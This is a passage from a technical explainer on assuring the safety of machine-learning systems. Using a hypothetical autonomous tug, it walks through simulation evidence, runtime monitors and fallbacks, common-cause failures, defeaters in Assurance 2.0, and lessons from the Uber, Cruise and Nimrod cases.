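There is also a conflict with the reliability model, because AMLAS calls for verification data that contain more difficult cases than real use does, while Dong and colleagues call for data that match real use. If the AI struggled only with kneeling people, a test set with one kneeling person in three would, without reweighting, badly overstate the tugs' failure rate, because only 2% of encounters on the site involve a kneeling person. The company can use the same runs for both purposes if it records the conditions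 of each run and reweights the runs by cell.

### Transfer from simulation

Nine-tenths of the tugs' record is simulated. Comparing how often the AI stopped in the simulator and on the site is a poor check on the simulated record, because the AI always stopped in both. A simulator without rain might have produced the same agreement.

The company should instead compare something that varies. Suppose it stages the same 50 encounters in both places and records how far away the AI first detects the person:

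| Conditions | Average distance on the site | Average distance in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 15 m | 15 m |
| Moderate rain, daylight | 9 m | 14 m |

The simulated rain is too easy. The company can adjust it until the distances agree, but then needs to check the adjusted version with new runs, because agreement with the runs used for tuning proves little. Until then, the simulated hours in rain shouldn't count towards the record. Dong and colleagues set similar conditions for using simulation: a justified level of realism, a wide enough range of scenarios, and at least some testing in the real world.

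A much larger example comes from air traffic control. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance case for a digital twin of the airspace above England, a virtual copy fed with real flight data. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, is building the twin with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI controllers. The case's top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for this purpose, not that the AI controllers are safe.

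Keane and colleagues check the digital twin in stages so that they can trace errors to their source, which they couldn't do by only comparing the finished twin with real air traffic. They compare the stored flight data with the real world, then the twin's replay of past flights with the stored data, and then its predicted flight paths with the replay. A fourth argument covers the AI controllers that use the twin. If the twin replays an aircraft's position correctly but predicts it wrongly, the fault is in the predictor. Because each comparison relies on the one before it, an error in the first undermines all the later ones.

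The twin must match the variation in real flights as well as the average, because an AI controller trained only on average descents might handle unusual ones badly. BADA, the standard industry model of aircraft performance, gives one predicted descent for a Boeing 737-800 from a given height. Real descents vary with the aircraft's weight, its settings and how quickly the pilots respond. The twin's predictor produces a spread of descents, and its developers propose two statistical measures of how well that spread matches reality, one of which is sensitive to rare extremes. The assurance case also needs separate claims for each aircraft type and manoeuvre, since a good overall figure could hide a poor one for climbing freighters, for example.

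Keane and colleagues list known simplifications too. The twin treats an instruction to fly "faster than" a speed as an instruction to fly at that speed, and it can't yet represent holding patterns. Its predictor was trained on flights between July and September 2019, so using it for winter traffic needs a separate extension argument. As a minimum, its average predictions have to be better than those of BADA, an older model, but that wouldn't show that the remaining errors are small enough. Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that the twin has met its goal. Their case sets out the evidence they still need and the standards it has to reach.

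The twin can also generate invented traffic, using a large language model to place the aircraft. GPT-5 passed every benchmark for simple scenarios once the researchers' software reported its mistakes and let it try again. This shows that the model can follow a request for, say, eight aircraft that don't come near each other. The claim that such scenarios resemble real traffic is separate in the case and has its own evidence. The company should likewise have separate evidence that its simulator can produce a kneeling mechanic on request and that the simulated mechanic looks like a real one.

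For the six untested cells, the company has no site runs to compare with the simulation. It could check the simulator on wet days and on dry nights, then trust it on wet nights. This replaces a closeness argument about the AI with one about the simulator, which may well be easier to defend because engineers understand how light reflects from a wet surface much better than how a network will respond to the resulting picture.

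### Similarity to another system or place

Suppose the tugs' supplier reports that the same software has driven 2 million hours at a port without striking anyone. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 strikes per million hours there, close to the company's target.

But port workers wear orange and have little reason to kneel on the road. If somebody knelt in a tug's path once in 10,000 hours, the whole record contains 200 encounters, as many as the company's own site produces in ten years. For kneeling people, 2 million hours at the port are therefore no stronger evidence than 200 staged runs, which can establish only that the miss rate is at most 1.5%. The company should transfer the port's record cell by cell. The hours with upright people in daylight may carry over quite well.

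The road-sign example in AMLAS includes three arguments of this kind. The images came from Germany, and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove the signs that British roads don't have. The car's camera is different from the one that took the images, but it has the same resolution and comparable performance. The developers start training from a network previously used to drive a lorry, because the scenes are similar.

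Each of these is a reasonable development choice, but as evidence of safety it depends on a list of differences that may be incomplete. For example, removing the German signs still leaves images from roads where traffic keeps to the right, so the remaining signs may stand in unfamiliar positions. Photographing a few hundred British signs with both cameras would be a fairly easy way to check two of the three arguments.

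Experiments suggest that such checks are worth doing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original. In *WILDS* (2021), Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides. The networks were about 93% accurate on unused patches of the training slides and about 70% accurate on slides from another hospital.

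These figures don't predict how much accuracy the tug's AI would lose on a wet night. Newer networks may lose less, and the tug's AI gets many frames of a person rather than one. But the company needs a miss rate below 1 in 2,000 in the six cells, and in both experiments a change that looked minor to people reduced the share of correct answers by more than a tenth.

### When the argument doesn't reach

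Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe what all these arguments have to close: the gap between the failure rate that testers estimate and the rate that occurs in use. They borrow a scale with four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. On the tug, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What is uncertain | On the tug |
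|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether anyone kneels on the road tonight |
| 2 | How strongly the data support an estimate | Whether 50 clean runs were luck |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether dummies stand in for people |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows how the parts of the problem are related | Whether posture, light and surface are the features that matter |

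More runs help at the second level but do almost nothing at the fourth. A narrow statistical interval can therefore overstate certainty, because it is calculated as if the third and fourth levels were settled.

Burton and Herd also look for doubt separately in the stated context, the evidence, and the inference from one to the other. They apply this to a network that detects pedestrians. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can show that the training images include every kind. One of their remedies is to require the vehicle to detect every obstacle instead, human or not. For the tug, this would remove the question of whether the AI recognises a kneeling mechanic as a person, but the tug would also stop for empty cardboard boxes.

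They think a convincing argument may be possible when people understand either the system's behaviour or its surroundings and task. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with 2023 methods. A neural network on an open city street is close to that case. The tug's network is no easier to understand, but the company controls the site, decides who may enter, and can change the lighting.

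The company can also deal with the six cells more directly. Rain after dark is rare while a test crew is on duty, but the crew could wet the road with a hose on any evening and stage the 6,000 varied encounters in about 500 hours. Until then, the company could park the tugs whenever the road is wet after sunset. They would lose more than 2% of their hours, because they would also stand idle when everyone on the road is upright. The company might prefer to keep the tugs running and rely on the laser scanner, which doesn't need daylight, but it would first have to show that the scanner detects someone lying on wet tarmac.

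## Using monitors and fallbacks where evidence is thin

The laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of the tug, and a short conventional program applies the brakes if something is too close. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a mechanic. If that works on wet tarmac at night, the company can limit the harm in its six untested cells without finding out exactly what the AI does there.

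Engineers in many industries pair a complicated component whose behavior they can't predict with a simple one that can overrule it. They then need strong evidence only about the simple component, which they can design, inspect and test by ordinary methods. The safety argument fails if the same condition makes both components fail.

### Four parts

| Part | Job | On the tug |
|---|---|---|
| AI channel | Does the work | Cameras and a neural network choose the path and speed |
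| Monitor | Checks whether the system is about to become unsafe | The scanner program compares the distance to the nearest object with the distance needed to stop |
| Switch | Takes control away from the AI | A relay disconnects the AI from the motor and brakes |
| Fallback | Brings the system to a safe state | Full braking, then the parking brake |

The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. At 10 km/h the tug needs 3.3 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the tug moves another 0.28 m between checks, so the switch must act once an object is within about 3.6 m. (This still assumes that nobody keeps walking towards a moving tug.)

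The monitor only has to confirm that the fallback could still stop the tug in time after the tug obeys the AI's command, so it doesn't need to check whether the command is a good one. Even if the AI drives the tug straight at a wall for reasons nobody understands, this does no harm while the wall is more than 3.6 m away.

Engineers call this design Simplex. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides on a project funded by the US Air Force, traces it to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University. Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) writes that the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

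In the original design, engineers have to trust both the fallback and the module that decides when to switch. That is easy enough when the fallback is a brake, but harder when it has to fly an aircraft home. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that doesn't require a trusted fallback controller. The fallback controller proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the decision module keeps a stored sequence ready. Engineers then have to trust only the decision module, including its predictions of how the vehicle will move.

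### The aviation standard

Aircraft engineers call the same approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. That edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, applied to unmanned aircraft and helped applicants show a regulator that a complex function couldn't make the aircraft fly unsafely. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance".

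The "alternative" applies only to the complex function, which may be a commercial product not developed to aerospace standards. The components that guard it still have to meet design assurance requirements. ASTM's guidance also covers how to set the safe boundaries and determine what these components cover.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 architecture to a learned component. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should keep that behavior from affecting safety if the monitors can detect the hazard. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace is a good candidate because conventional navigation equipment can determine its position, but a person in the road is harder to detect.

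### What the company has to claim

The monitor template that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl has separate claims for the AI-based sensor, the guards that check it, and the recovery actions, and a further claim that together they provide the required safety. That last claim needs most of the difficult reasoning, because the combination can be unsafe even when each part works as specified.

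The template has three kinds of guard:

| Guard | What it checks | On the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions are ones the AI can handle | A rain gauge |
| Health | Whether the AI shows signs of trouble | A test of whether its answer flips when the picture changes slightly |
| Behaviour | Whether the AI's outputs stay within limits | The scanner, and a limit on commanded speed |

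Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and recovery actions in their example so that engineers can verify them conventionally. They also expect the designer to show that there is a safe and useful region that engineers can describe more simply than the AI itself. The region has to be useful as well as safe because safety alone could be achieved by leaving the tug parked.

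A guard also has to solve an easier problem than the AI does. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, points out that if a conventional program could always work out the right answer, engineers would use it instead of the AI. The scanner program qualifies because checking whether anything is within 3.6 m is much easier than telling whether an object is a person who is about to step out.

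### How much the scanner reduces the risk

Suppose the AI fails to stop for someone once in 100,000 hours. This is the upper limit from the company's 300,000 hours if simulated hours count in full, and it is ten times the target. In most conditions, the scanner misses one person in a hundred, so its failure probability *p* is 0.01. In some conditions it is blind and misses everyone. If *c* is the share of the AI's failures that happen in those conditions, then:

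strike rate = AI failure rate × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*]

The term *c* accounts for AI failures that occur when the scanner cannot detect them, and (1 − *c*)*p* accounts for those the scanner could have caught but missed.

| *c* | Strikes per million hours | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | One-tenth |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | One-fifth |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | Over |

A better scanner would barely help in the bottom row. Cutting *p* to 0.001 lowers the rate from 1.09 to 1.01 strikes per million hours, and even a scanner that missed people only when blind would leave the rate at 1. With the existing scanner, the company meets its target only if *c* is below about 0.09.

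The scanner also reduces the testing needed for the six wet-night cells. To use either the AI or the scanner alone there, the company would have to show a miss rate below 1 in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 varied encounters without a miss. If the two fail independently, an AI that misses 1 person in 20 and a scanner that misses 1 in 100 together miss 1 in 2,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 encounters without a miss support the AI's figure and 300 support the scanner's. But if *c* is 0.1 in those cells, the pair misses about 1 person in 183, which is about 11 times the limit.

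The company can measure *p* with 300 staged encounters, but it can't measure *c* the same way. To show that *c* is below 0.01, it would need about 300 AI failures, none of them in conditions that blind the scanner. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 30 million hours. The company could provoke failures with difficult scenes, but those might have different causes from the failures in real use. It therefore has to look for conditions that could both make the AI fail and blind the scanner.

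### Common causes

Heavy rain is the obvious condition in which both the AI and the scanner could fail. Suppose that in ten million hours the AI would fail 100 times, and the scanner would be blind in ten of those cases, nine in heavy rain and one in steam from a vent. Then *c* is 0.1. Parking the tugs before the rain turns heavy would prevent only nine of the 100 failures, but those are nine of the ten in which the scanner is blind. The scanner would be blind in one of the remaining 91, so *c* would fall to 1/91, or about 0.01, and the strike rate would fall from 1.09 to about 0.2 per million hours.

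The rain gauge is now a safety component. If it missed one downpour in ten, the strike rate would rise to nearly 0.3, so the company also needs evidence about the gauge.

In engineering, a common cause is a single event or condition that defeats several protections. Weather is the most obvious example, but there are others. The AI may miss a person lying on the road because few training images show one, and the scanner will miss the same person if its beam runs 40 cm above the ground. Mud from one puddle can cover both the camera and the scanner. The AI and the scanner also rely on the tug's brakes, so a brake failure defeats both.

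Adding sensors doesn't necessarily solve this. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time, provided they fail independently. They expect rain to make sensors err in different ways, so comparing their outputs would often expose the problem. An object missing from all the training data is more dangerous, because the sensors may all consistently miss it, leaving no disagreement to detect. The template's remedies are to use different kinds of input and separate computers, and to include any remaining dependence in the calculation.

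### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

The company would also like a guard that stops the tug whenever the AI sees something unlike its training data. One method trains the network to report a confidence *k* between 0 and 1 with each prediction *P*. During training, the software replaces the prediction with a blend of *P* and the right answer *T*:

*kP* + (1 − *k*)*T*

A low *k* moves the blend towards the right answer, so the network benefits from reporting low confidence on images it would get wrong. Training also penalises low *k*, because otherwise the network could report low confidence on every image. Because *k* is not a probability, the company would have to run tests to find the value at which the tug should stop, and repeat them whenever it retrained the network.

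Another method alters the features of an image that most influenced the answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. It works with almost any network, but it doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar scenes. A network that mistakes a kneeling mechanic for empty road may give the same wrong answer for every altered version of the image.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Jingyang Zhang, Jingkang Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares dozens of detectors. One of its measures is how often a detector rates an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one, which guessing would do half the time. For networks trained on ImageNet, the better detectors did this more than nine times in ten when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but only about three-quarters of the time when they were similar. The lower figure is more relevant here because a road with a mechanic kneeling on it looks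 much like a road without one. Neither figure gives the tug's miss rate, which would depend on how many false stops the company accepted.

Adelard has become more cautious about monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. Its 2021 template described learned confidence as an effective environment monitor. In 2026, Adelard advised against relying heavily on such monitors, because all the detection methods assume that the training data match real use. It also warned against using a network's confidence value in reliability calculations.

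### False alarms and late supervisors

A fatal crash shows how several protections can fail together. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her as a vehicle. The laser sensor then switched between "other" and "vehicle" before classifying her as "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Although the car had detected her for several seconds, its tracking software never determined where she was going.

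A monitor that uses the same software as the AI to interpret the scene would make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to several published safety systems for driverless cars, which check the AI's planned movements against the AI's own model of its surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the monitor can't protect her. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate safety system could treat everything it detects as an unidentified object and keep well clear of it.

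According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while the computer was driving. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone and turned the wheel only a fraction of a second before impact.

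The tug company will face the same temptation to suppress false alarms. If the scanner stops each tug for a drifting plastic bag or a box once every ten hours, the fleet will have 1,000 false stops a year. At the assumed rate, the AI fails to stop for a person only once in ten years, so staff will see about 10,000 false stops for every one that might save somebody. If they respond by switching the scanner off for a tenth of operating hours, those hours alone contribute one strike per million. Even with *c* at 0.01, the total is then about 1.2, over the target. The case therefore needs evidence about false stops and who can switch the scanner off.

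Human supervisors are too slow to replace the scanner. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automation. A tug at 10 km/h travels 7.5 m in that time, before it starts braking, which is farther than the scanner's 5 m range. A supervisor can still do jobs that allow more time, such as calling the tugs in before a storm or checking a road before a stopped tug sets off again.

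Adelard expects a human to be the usual fallback for an AI, because a conventional program can rarely do the AI's whole job. A human fallback is safe only if something else has already made the situation stable enough to give the person time to act.

### When stopping does harm

For a slow tug, braking is nearly always safer than continuing, provided the tug doesn't block a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews, and most did not involve the kind of harm that collision monitors detect. Other machines have no fallback as simple as braking. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

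A fallback can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about six metres. The tug company could prevent this kind of dragging by requiring a tug to stay still after any contact until someone has looked underneath. But a person pinned against a wall would then need somebody to release the brakes quickly.

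The company should therefore analyse the fallback for hazards just as it analysed the AI. Bloomfield and colleagues list several responses milder than a full stop, including temporarily correcting course and running at reduced speed. Milder responses usually depend more on knowing what is around the vehicle, so they are harder to assure.

### Protection in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure a simple guard but it intervenes crudely, while a guard that uses AI can react earlier and more smoothly but is hard to assure. They propose using both in layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant's control system runs the reactor. If conditions drift, a limitation system brings them back within bounds while the plant keeps working. If that fails, a shutdown system acts, and the safety argument relies on the shutdown system alone for strong assurance.

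For a driverless car, the middle layer could be a second AI with different sensors or software. Suppose the main AI recognises a cardboard box ahead and is ready to drive over it. The emergency brake, which can't identify boxes, would stop the car abruptly. The middle layer can't identify the box either, but it detects an obstruction early enough to change lanes. In the assurance case, the middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare, so modest evidence for it is enough.

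This avoids multiplying the layers' failure rates together. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't justify doing so for very reliable systems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that there is no strong reason to expect the layers to fail independently, because some situations are hard for every system to interpret. But they think engineers can establish modest confidence in independence or find signs that it is absent.

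Their proposal still relies on a last layer that detects every relevant hazard without AI. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side-on collisions at intersections. One could reply that the cause hardly matters in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. This argument is convincing for a tug that always brakes but weaker for a car, which has to choose between the two and may not detect the danger in time to do either.

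Layers can also interfere with one another. The main AI may have to reject a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake, and choose a worse one instead. Designers therefore have to develop the layers together, while keeping them different enough that one mistake doesn't make them all fail.

To reduce false alarms, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, and a reliable detector to choose between them. The tug might use a short scanner range in a warehouse aisle, where shelves stand close to its path, and the full 5 m on open roads. The detector then becomes critical, because the short range would give too little warning at full speed on an open road.

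Bloomfield and Rushby also welcome efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy. They say Dong and colleagues' cell-by-cell method meets many of their requirements, but they would add runtime checks because so much of its evidence is statistical. They base their own preference for layers on reasoning about designs rather than on trials that compare them, and they call for working examples and practical evaluation.

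### Advice from British regulators

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends reducing, as far as practicable, how much safety depends on the AI. One way is to have monitors "developed using traditional techniques" limit the behaviour of the whole system. For uncrewed aircraft whose AI adapts in use, the paper suggests "safety net" architectures, manual overrides, "kill" switches and operational restrictions.

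The notice is guidance rather than new rules, and under it a monitor can't make up for poor development of the AI. It says testing can't replace appropriate development assurance. Applicants should acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously and include that uncertainty in the safety case. On the tug, this would mean stating a range for *c* rather than choosing 0.01 because it meets the target.

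Adelard's 2026 report for the nuclear regulator sets out three claims an operator might make about AI failures: that the system can tolerate them, that other components or people prevent them from causing harm, and that the AI reduces more serious risks than it creates. Different hazards in the same system may need different claims.

Bloomfield also co-wrote Adelard's 2021 template, so the agreement between Adelard's documents and his work with Rushby isn't fully independent support. The Military Aviation Authority, which is outside that group, gives similar advice.

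Tolerating failures is the simplest option because safety doesn't depend on the AI being right. If a mechanical stop prevents a valve from opening too far, and every position it can still reach is safe, no command from the AI can put the valve in an unsafe position. Adelard adds that a random number generator would be equally safe behind such a stop, so the operator also has to show that the AI is worth using.

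Adelard thinks full autonomy will probably be limited to systems where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. The tugs share the roads with staff, so the company can't enclose them completely. But it could put a barrier around the repair area that is strong enough to stop a loaded tug at full speed. The barrier would protect a mechanic kneeling behind it even if the cameras and the scanner both missed him.

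## Looking for flaws in the argument

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they tend to collect reasons why it is safe. A reviewer has to look for reasons why the case might be wrong. Engineers call a stated reason of this kind a defeater.

### Three ways to attack one argument

Suppose that the tug company, instead of hosing a road and staging thousands of encounters, writes this about its six untested cells:

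> The AI stopped for every dummy on dry roads after dark and on wet roads by day. The six untested cells behave like these neighbours. The AI will therefore miss fewer than 1 person in 2,000 there.

A reviewer can attack the claim, the inference or the evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives each attack a name:

| Defeater | Target | On the tug | What would settle it |
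|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The AI misses kneeling people on wet roads after dark | Runs on a hosed road |
| Undercutting | The inference | The AI may cope with wet roads and with darkness, but not with both | Detection distances on a wet road after dark |
| Undermining | The evidence | The laser scanner was on during the tests and may have made some of the stops | A log of when the scanner took control |

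A rebutting defeater needs its own evidence. If the crew hoses a road and the AI misses a dummy once in 20 runs, the claim is seriously in doubt, because a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce a miss in 20 runs only 1% of the time. But 20 runs without a miss wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim, because by the 3/*n* rule the miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

The undercutting defeater shows only that the claim could be false even if every test result is accurate. Say the AI detects a kneeling dummy at 15 m on a dry road by day, and that a wet surface or darkness alone shortens this to 9 m. The tug needs 3.3 m to stop, so it passes all three tests. If the two 6 m losses add up, the AI detects a person on a wet road after dark at 3 m, which is too late for the tug to stop.

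The undermining defeater may have a simple answer. The relay that hands control to the scanner keeps a log, and if the log shows that the relay never acted, the AI made the stops. If nobody had raised the defeater, the company might have credited the AI with stops that the scanner made.

Reviewers of an extension argument should look for undercutting defeaters first, because they can find one at a desk with no new data.

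### What happens to a doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built their method, Assurance 2.0, around doubts about the argument. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the reviewers have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out the rules. Anyone may attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top. The investigation can end in three ways:

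- The doubt is right, and the company has to change the case, and perhaps the tug.
- The doubt is wrong, and it stays in the file with the reason, so that the next reviewer needn't start again.
- The doubt is right but insignificant, and the company accepts it openly as a residual doubt.

A refutation can have defeaters too. If the relay's log is missing for the first week of tests, the doubt about the scanner applies again to that week's runs.

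When an exploratory defeater turns out to be right, the method marks the affected claim "unsupported" rather than "false". The AI may well stop for people on wet roads after dark, but the company can no longer justify that claim.

In eliminative argumentation, the writer of an assurance case starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. Engineers have used this method on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One version expresses confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of those identified, such as eight out of ten. This score isn't a probability, and the writer can raise it by adding silly doubts that are easy to refute. *Defeater Cards* (2026) describes such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each doubt, with its rationale, assumptions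 and severity. The rationale matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a later reviewer can then check why.

### Making each step follow

Assurance 2.0 also requires each step to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that a step whose support only "strongly suggests" its conclusion is either a fallacy or missing a premise.

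The company's argument about its six cells fails this test. The company could repair it by adding the premise that a wet surface and darkness together never shorten the detection distance by more than 11 m. That would leave at least 4 m, which is enough for the tug to stop. The conclusion would then follow, but the company has no evidence for the new premise, so it must find some or record the doubt. Stating the premise lets a reviewer see the weak point, though it doesn't make anyone safer.

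Many missing premises concern completeness. When an author splits a claim into parts, Assurance 2.0 calls for a "side-claim" that the parts cover the whole. The company's 60 cells include only dry, wet and dusty roads, so their side-claim is that the site has no other surfaces. A single frosty morning is a defeater for this side-claim, and it also reveals a new hazard because ice lengthens the stopping distance.

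Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems, which their developers understand almost completely. The scanner's short program fits that description. The company will record many more doubts about the camera network, and the method provides no way to resolve them.

### Weighing the evidence

A test result also supports some claims better than others. Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured", such as 50 clean runs with a kneeling dummy, from "something useful", such as a miss rate of at most 1 in 2,000. To judge how well the evidence *E* separates the useful claim *C* from its opposite, they suggest a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

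log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

The ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. At a miss rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance of 50 clean runs is 97.5%. At 1 in 10 it is 0.5%, so the runs are strong evidence against a miss rate that high. But at 1 in 100 the chance is still 60.5%. The ratio is then only 1.6, so the 50 runs barely distinguish an adequate AI from one whose miss rate is 20 times too high.

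More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping, because after 50 clean runs another is no surprise. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

### Putting a number on confidence

A manager may still want one figure for the whole case. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in the claim for each of the 60 cells. Multiplying these figures gives 55% confidence in all 60 claims together. Adding up the doubts is more cautious and leaves 40%. Bloomfield and Rushby offered both calculations in 2024, but pointed out that removing part of the argument raises the result. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use.

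Averaging has the opposite fault. If we have 99% confidence in 54 cells and none in the other six, the average is 89%. Weighting the cells by operating hours raises the average to 97%, even though the fleet could strike 20 people a year.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for such faults in twelve published methods. Where they could, the two NASA researchers reproduced the inventors' own examples and then changed the inputs. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that didn't suit the exercise. (Bloomfield and Rushby write that all twelve failed, which overstates the finding.)

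In one example, a method calculated 89.5% confidence in a system's safety, with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. In another example, two claims with 95% and 50% confidence averaged 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

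Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method calculates confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. A claim with almost no support would fail that review before anyone averaged it. They also multiply by confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard-list example, this gives 76.5% when that confidence is the original 85%, and 0.009% if someone still did the calculation with 0.01%. They consider the splitting example contrived because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

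These replies deal with the extreme cases. They help less when one reviewer accepts a claim that another would put at 50%, because the safeguard is then the reviewer's judgement. A calculation that avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples also doesn't provide the controlled experiments or historical studies they asked for.

Numbers can still expose a weak decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R*, where *p* is the probability that the argument is right:

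*R* = *p* × (risk if it is right) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose there is no scanner and the tugs exactly meet their target of one strike per million hours if the argument about the six cells is right. If the argument is wrong, the AI always fails in those cells and the rate is about 2,000. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 21 strikes per million hours, nearly all of which come from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

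### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The duct and the refuelling equipment had both been on the aircraft for years, and the safety case missed the danger they created together. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss.

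Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the 2006 Nimrod crash, blamed the failures of the aircraft's safety case partly on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer could have challenged this by pointing out that the early years came before the refuelling equipment was fitted. Instead, the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence's team still signed it off.

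Haddon-Cave warned that a case written to argue that an aircraft is safe, rather than to find what might make it unsafe, tends to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written closer to the people who operate the equipment, and call them "risk cases". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) likewise recommends critical review and a search for counter-evidence, to keep unsupported claims from becoming self-fulfilling.

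### Do assurance cases work?

The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people, but not how often good ones prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, complained in 2011 that most of the literature on safety cases offered opinions or advice on writing them, with little data on whether they work. Comparing industries doesn't settle whether they work, because those that adopted safety cases after a disaster usually changed other things at the same time.

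The studies that Graydon and Holloway discuss are small and test ways of calculating confidence, not whether a safety case makes a system safer. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. Cyra and Górski's formula differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points. But they tuned and tested the formula on the same data, and its agreement with the students doesn't show that the formula or the students were right.

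Nair and colleagues showed their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. The survey measured the experts' opinions after a presentation, and Graydon and Holloway note that people in surveys sometimes feel compelled to give answers they think support the researchers' hypothesis.

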